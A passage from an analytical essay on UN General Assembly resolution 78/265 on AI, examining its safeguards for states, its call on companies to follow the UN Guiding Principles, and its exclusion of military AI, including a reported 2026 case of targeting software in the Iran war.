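The omissions are more serious. They are clear when the resolution is compared with a 2026 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which also covers welfare administration. The recommendations in the table come from *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

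| Missing from paragraph 6 | Consequence for the fraud software | High Commissioner's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| risk threshold | the ministry chooses its own acceptable error rate | do not deploy certain systems if their risks cannot be effectively mitigated |
| responsible authority | the ministry can mark its own work | independent audits and oversight bodies |
| deadlines | the ministry can put off the next review indefinitely | continuous due diligence |
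| duty to publish results | claimants may never learn the error rate | public registries and published impact assessments |

The High Commissioner's threshold is still not numerical, and his recommendations are not binding either. Juan García Salamanca notes in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the report ends by inviting states to use the UN human rights office's advisory services and does not propose a binding compliance mechanism.

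### Is the looseness justified?

The best argument for loose wording is that states differ greatly in what they can do. A rule requiring an independent audit of every high-risk system is of little use in a country with no qualified auditors. Rwanda, for instance, is still planning AI training for its procurement departments, according to the Working Group. The UN General Assembly recognised these differences in the resolution's preamble and called AI governance an "evolving area".

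The Assembly also wanted national rules to be "interoperable", meaning that they work together without being identical. A vendor could then reuse much of its testing in several countries. The Working Group counted over 1,000 AI-related standards worldwide, so the Assembly had some reason not to add a rival set. Loose wording also leaves room for innovation and better testing methods, and it probably helped the resolution pass without a vote.

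These arguments justify much of the flexibility, but not all of it. Limited capacity is a reason to give poorer states help and more time, but not a good reason to leave out notice, because a ministry that can afford fraud software can also add a sentence to its letters. Interoperability requires states' rules to have something in common, yet two states could both follow 6(b) while one classifies a program as high-risk and the other classifies it as harmless. The innovation argument is weak for welfare because claimants, unlike consumers with a bad product, cannot switch to another provider.

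Nine civil society groups were fairly positive about the measures in a joint statement published by ARTICLE 19. They called them a "useful menu of options" for states and companies, but complained that the wording of paragraph 6 hedges its call for inclusive and equitable participation. "Menu" is about right, since a government that wants to regulate AI well will find most of the main headings there, but any government is free to adopt none of the measures.

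### What paragraph 9 asks of companies

In paragraph 9, the Assembly encouraged companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and to obey the laws that already apply to them, though the latter adds almost nothing. Much of the rest of the paragraph is about fair competition.

The Guiding Principles have more content. They rest on three ideas: states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims need access to a remedy. To meet their responsibility, companies should carry out human rights due diligence. For the vendor of the fraud software, this would mean:

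1. finding out whom the software could harm, including by talking to claimants or groups that represent them;
2. acting on the findings, for example by changing the software or refusing a contract that allows automatic suspensions;
3. checking whether the changes worked once the ministry is using the software;
4. telling the public how it is dealing with the risks.

The company's responsibility then depends on its part in the harm. If the vendor trained the software on data it knew to be biased, it has contributed to the discrimination and should help remedy it. A cloud provider that hosts the software may be linked to the harm only through its business, but it should still use any leverage it has, such as its contract terms, to prevent or reduce the harm. Smaller companies can use simpler procedures unless the potential harm is severe.

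The Assembly did not mention due diligence in paragraph 9 or elsewhere in the resolution. A 2023 Human Rights Council text did, and it encouraged both states and companies to implement the Guiding Principles. This matters for the example because the ministry buys AI as well as regulating it. The Working Group also applies due diligence to states' own purchases of AI.

The High Commissioner went further in 2026 and, as García Salamanca explains, treated due diligence as a legal obligation of states that predates AI and applies once harm is foreseeable. After so many documented cases of biased software, the welfare ministry could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

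### Has anyone used these provisions?

There is little evidence that anyone has used paragraphs 6 and 9 of resolution 78/265. The clearest official reference to the resolution is in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly recalled resolution 78/265 by number, along with four others, but did not mention either paragraph. It put "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" on the Dialogue's agenda, which overlaps with 6(k), but the wording is so common that it may have come from elsewhere.

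The Working Group's 2025 report covers almost the same subjects as paragraphs 6 and 9, but its overview of AI governance cites the resolution only in a footnote listing UN texts and intergovernmental declarations. No known court ruling relies on either paragraph.

Many national rules resemble items in paragraph 6, but this is weak evidence that the resolution influenced them. Some are older than the resolution. New York City has enforced its law on bias audits for hiring software since 2023, and Portugal amended its labour code that year to cover decisions based on algorithms. South Korea passed its AI framework act in December 2024, nine months after sponsoring the resolution, but the Working Group describes the act without crediting the resolution.

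The clearest influence is that of US policy on the resolution. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. That order required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the US government, but paragraph 6 of the resolution contains no such requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

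## The exclusion of military AI

Resolution 78/265 excludes military AI only through a definition in its preamble, which limits "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, for the purpose of the resolution, to those "in the non-military domain". The UN General Assembly did not define that domain, and no operative paragraph repeats the phrase. The closest wording is in item 6(d), on teaching the public about "domains of appropriate civil use".

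The limit to non-military systems clearly applies to the safeguards in paragraph 6, which are ways of promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. It is less clear whether the limit applies to paragraph 5, which contains the life-cycle rule and the stop-use clause, because this is the only operative paragraph about AI systems that never uses the defined phrase.

### Does paragraph 5 cover military systems?

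Paragraph 5 can be read broadly to cover all AI, including military AI. The Assembly attached the non-military limit to one phrase and omitted that phrase only from this paragraph, which looks deliberate. Human rights law also applies to soldiers, so a statement of that law would be oddly incomplete if it covered only civilian systems.

On a narrow reading, the limit applies to the whole resolution. Lawyers interpret treaties in light of their context and purpose, and often read resolutions similarly. This resolution's title is about sustainable development, and the Assembly adopted it under an agenda item on economic and social conferences. The Assembly had another reason to drop the adjectives, since paragraph 5 has to cover untrustworthy systems.

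The resolution is drafted too loosely for the missing phrase to prove much. Item 4(b) refers to ensuring that AI systems "around the world" are safe, secure and trustworthy. If the definition were inserted there, the item would mean that states should ensure that every AI system in the world is non-military, which nobody intended.

Both readings are inferences from the text. The choice between them matters little for the life-cycle sentence, because human rights law applies to armed forces anyway. It matters more for the stop-use clause. The narrow reading is more convincing there, because a text about development would be unlikely to call on armies to give up some of their systems without saying so explicitly.

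### The law that still applies to armies

The exclusion limits a recommendation, so it does not change any state's legal duties. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still applies in war, except for provisions that a state lawfully suspends. The right not to be arbitrarily killed continues, but the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. That law, also called international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. An attacker has these duties whether a person or a program suggested the target.

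In resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the General Assembly affirmed that humanitarian law and human rights law apply to "matters governed by" them throughout the life cycle of military AI. It listed the same eleven stages as resolution 78/265. The words "matters governed by" leave room for an old disagreement about how far human rights law applies to armed forces abroad. The United States has long argued that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not cover what its forces do outside its territory.

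### Objections and reasons

In the joint statement that ARTICLE 19 published, nine civil society groups objected to the exclusion on three grounds.

The groups argued that blanket exemptions for the military and national security are inconsistent with international law. This is correct for exemptions from legal duties, but resolution 78/265 creates no such exemptions. The objection is stronger as a warning that others may copy the resolution's exclusion of military AI. The groups criticized the EU AI Act, a binding law, for "dangerous loopholes" that benefit police, migration control and national security authorities. States have since reused the UN exclusion, including in the Russian draft of November 2026.

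They also argued that military AI needs standards of safety and trustworthiness at least as much as civilian AI does. This is hard to dispute, since a targeting error can kill people within minutes. But not every safeguard in paragraph 6 suits war. Armies can test software before deployment, monitor its errors and have people review its suggestions, but they will not give people notice and an explanation before bombing them. The objection therefore supports standards for military AI, though not necessarily all the safeguards in paragraph 6.

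Finally, the groups complained that there is no standard for telling military AI from civilian AI, especially for dual-use systems, which have both uses.

The resolution gives no reason for excluding military AI, so the reason has to be inferred from what states did. The exclusion probably made consensus easier. The resolution was adopted without a vote, which any state could have prevented by requesting one. Nine months later, North Korea and Russia voted against the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations.

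In March 2024, other UN forums covered only part of military AI, so their existence only partly justifies the exclusion. States had discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. There was no such forum for military AI in general, including software that recommends targets to a human commander. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), notes that the Assembly took up the subject only at the session that began in September 2024, and that smaller groups of states had previously discussed it outside the UN.

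### Police, borders and intelligence

A government could decide whether a system is military based on who uses it or what it is for, and these two tests often give different results.

| System | Judged by user | Judged by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| facial recognition run by city police | covered | covered |
| the same software run by France's gendarmerie, a police force that belongs to the armed forces | excluded | covered |
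| mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, part of the defence department | excluded | depends on the operation |
| mass surveillance by Britain's GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary | covered | depends on the operation |
| an army hospital's software for reading scans | excluded | covered |
| targeting software that an army uses in war | excluded | excluded |

An AI system's purpose is a better test of whether it is military than who uses it. If the user determined its status, a government could avoid the resolution's recommendations by handing its street cameras to the army. The same surveillance would also count as military in the United States and civilian in the United Kingdom, because different kinds of agencies conduct it.

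Police work is usually easy to classify by purpose, but border control is harder. Software that scores visa applications is clearly civilian. A drone patrolling a border might look for migrants, smugglers or enemy soldiers, possibly on the same flight. UNODA mentions border security, counter-terrorism and counter-piracy in its account of military AI, and a government could cite this to argue that its border drones fall outside resolution 78/265.

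For intelligence work, the most important point is that resolution 78/265 excludes only the military domain. The EU AI Act, by contrast, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agency that monitors journalists in peacetime therefore cannot avoid the resolution's stop-use clause just by calling the work national security, but would have to show that the work is military.

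The word "exclusively" in the EU Act also means that a dual-use system remains subject to the law for its civilian uses. The resolution contains no such rule.

### A commercial model in a targeting system

The 2026 war in Iran is a test case for the exclusion of military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in the war. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The system was reportedly running Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

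One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is disputed:

- Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.
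- The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

It is well established that US forces used Maven to help find targets, but not that Claude or any other AI contributed to the deaths in Minab.

Maven is military in this use whichever test one applies. Claude is harder to classify, because office workers and programmers use it too. One solution is to classify each stage of the model's life cycle separately. The safeguards in paragraph 6 cover its development and testing as a general product. Once a contractor has built it into a targeting system, the combined system is in the military domain. The sale to the contractor falls between these stages, and the Assembly did not say whether a buyer's military purpose makes the sale military.

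The stop-use clause applies to Maven on the wide reading of paragraph 5 but not on the narrow one. Even on the wide reading, Maven would probably pass the impossibility test, since an army can use such software to find lawful targets. Whether it poses undue risks would depend on facts that are not public, such as how old its data was and how carefully officers checked its suggestions.

The law of armed conflict applies in any case. A school is a civilian object unless armed forces are using it for military purposes, and attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target. If officers relied on old records that they could have checked, they may have broken the duty to verify, whether or not they used AI.

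The exclusion also does little to reduce companies' human rights responsibilities. The Assembly did not limit paragraph 9, on the UN Guiding Principles, to a particular kind of AI system, and the Principles apply to all companies, including those that sell to armies.

### The Assembly's resolutions on military AI

South Korea and the Netherlands have led a separate resolution on military AI every year since 2024 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament.

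| Version | Vote | Main follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| resolution 79/239, plenary, 24 December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | report by the Secretary-General |
| resolution 80/58, plenary, 1 December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | three-day exchange in Geneva |
| 2026 draft, First Committee, 30 October 2026 | 171 for | "structured dialogue" |

Support grew less than the rise from 159 to 167 votes suggests. The UN General Assembly voted on the first version on Christmas Eve, and 27 states did not take part. That version had received 165 votes in committee, six fewer than the 171 reported for the latest version by Nguyen (2026) in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. Opposition has become more significant, however, since the United States turned against the text in 2025. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained that year,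 according to the United Nations.

These resolutions call for less restraint and more discussion than 78/265 does. In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, but it did not ask them to stop using any system. However, the Assembly has continued to discuss military AI, whereas 78/265 set up no follow-up of its own.

The discussions have not produced any agreed limits. Klare reports that the United States did not attend the Geneva exchange in June 2026. The options there ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but most participants agreed that further talks would be useful.

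States have gone further on particular weapons:

- **Nuclear weapons.** In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded continued human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, much closer than the votes on military AI in general.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. In November 2026, 128 states at a UN conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban. Opposition from major arms producers, including the United States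 and Russia, left open whether any future measures would be binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly repeated the non-military limit in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which set up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI governance. The limit is again in the preamble, but this time it expressly covers the resolution and the activities of both bodies, which "do not refer to" AI for military purposes.

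States tightened this wording as they negotiated. The second revised draft of the UN General Assembly text mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The third revision added that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth, in July 2025, replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and extended the limit to the work of the panel and the Dialogue. At least some governments evidently wanted to keep military AI out.

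The panel can assess research on how often a general-purpose model makes mistakes, but a chapter on how the same model performs in a targeting system would exceed its mandate. The Dialogue's agenda includes human rights but also excludes military AI.

The 2025 wording also slightly supports the wide reading of paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265. It shows that the Assembly can limit an entire resolution in plain words, which it did not do in 2024. But states wrote the 2025 text 17 months later, and they may have made the limit explicit because they thought it had applied all along.
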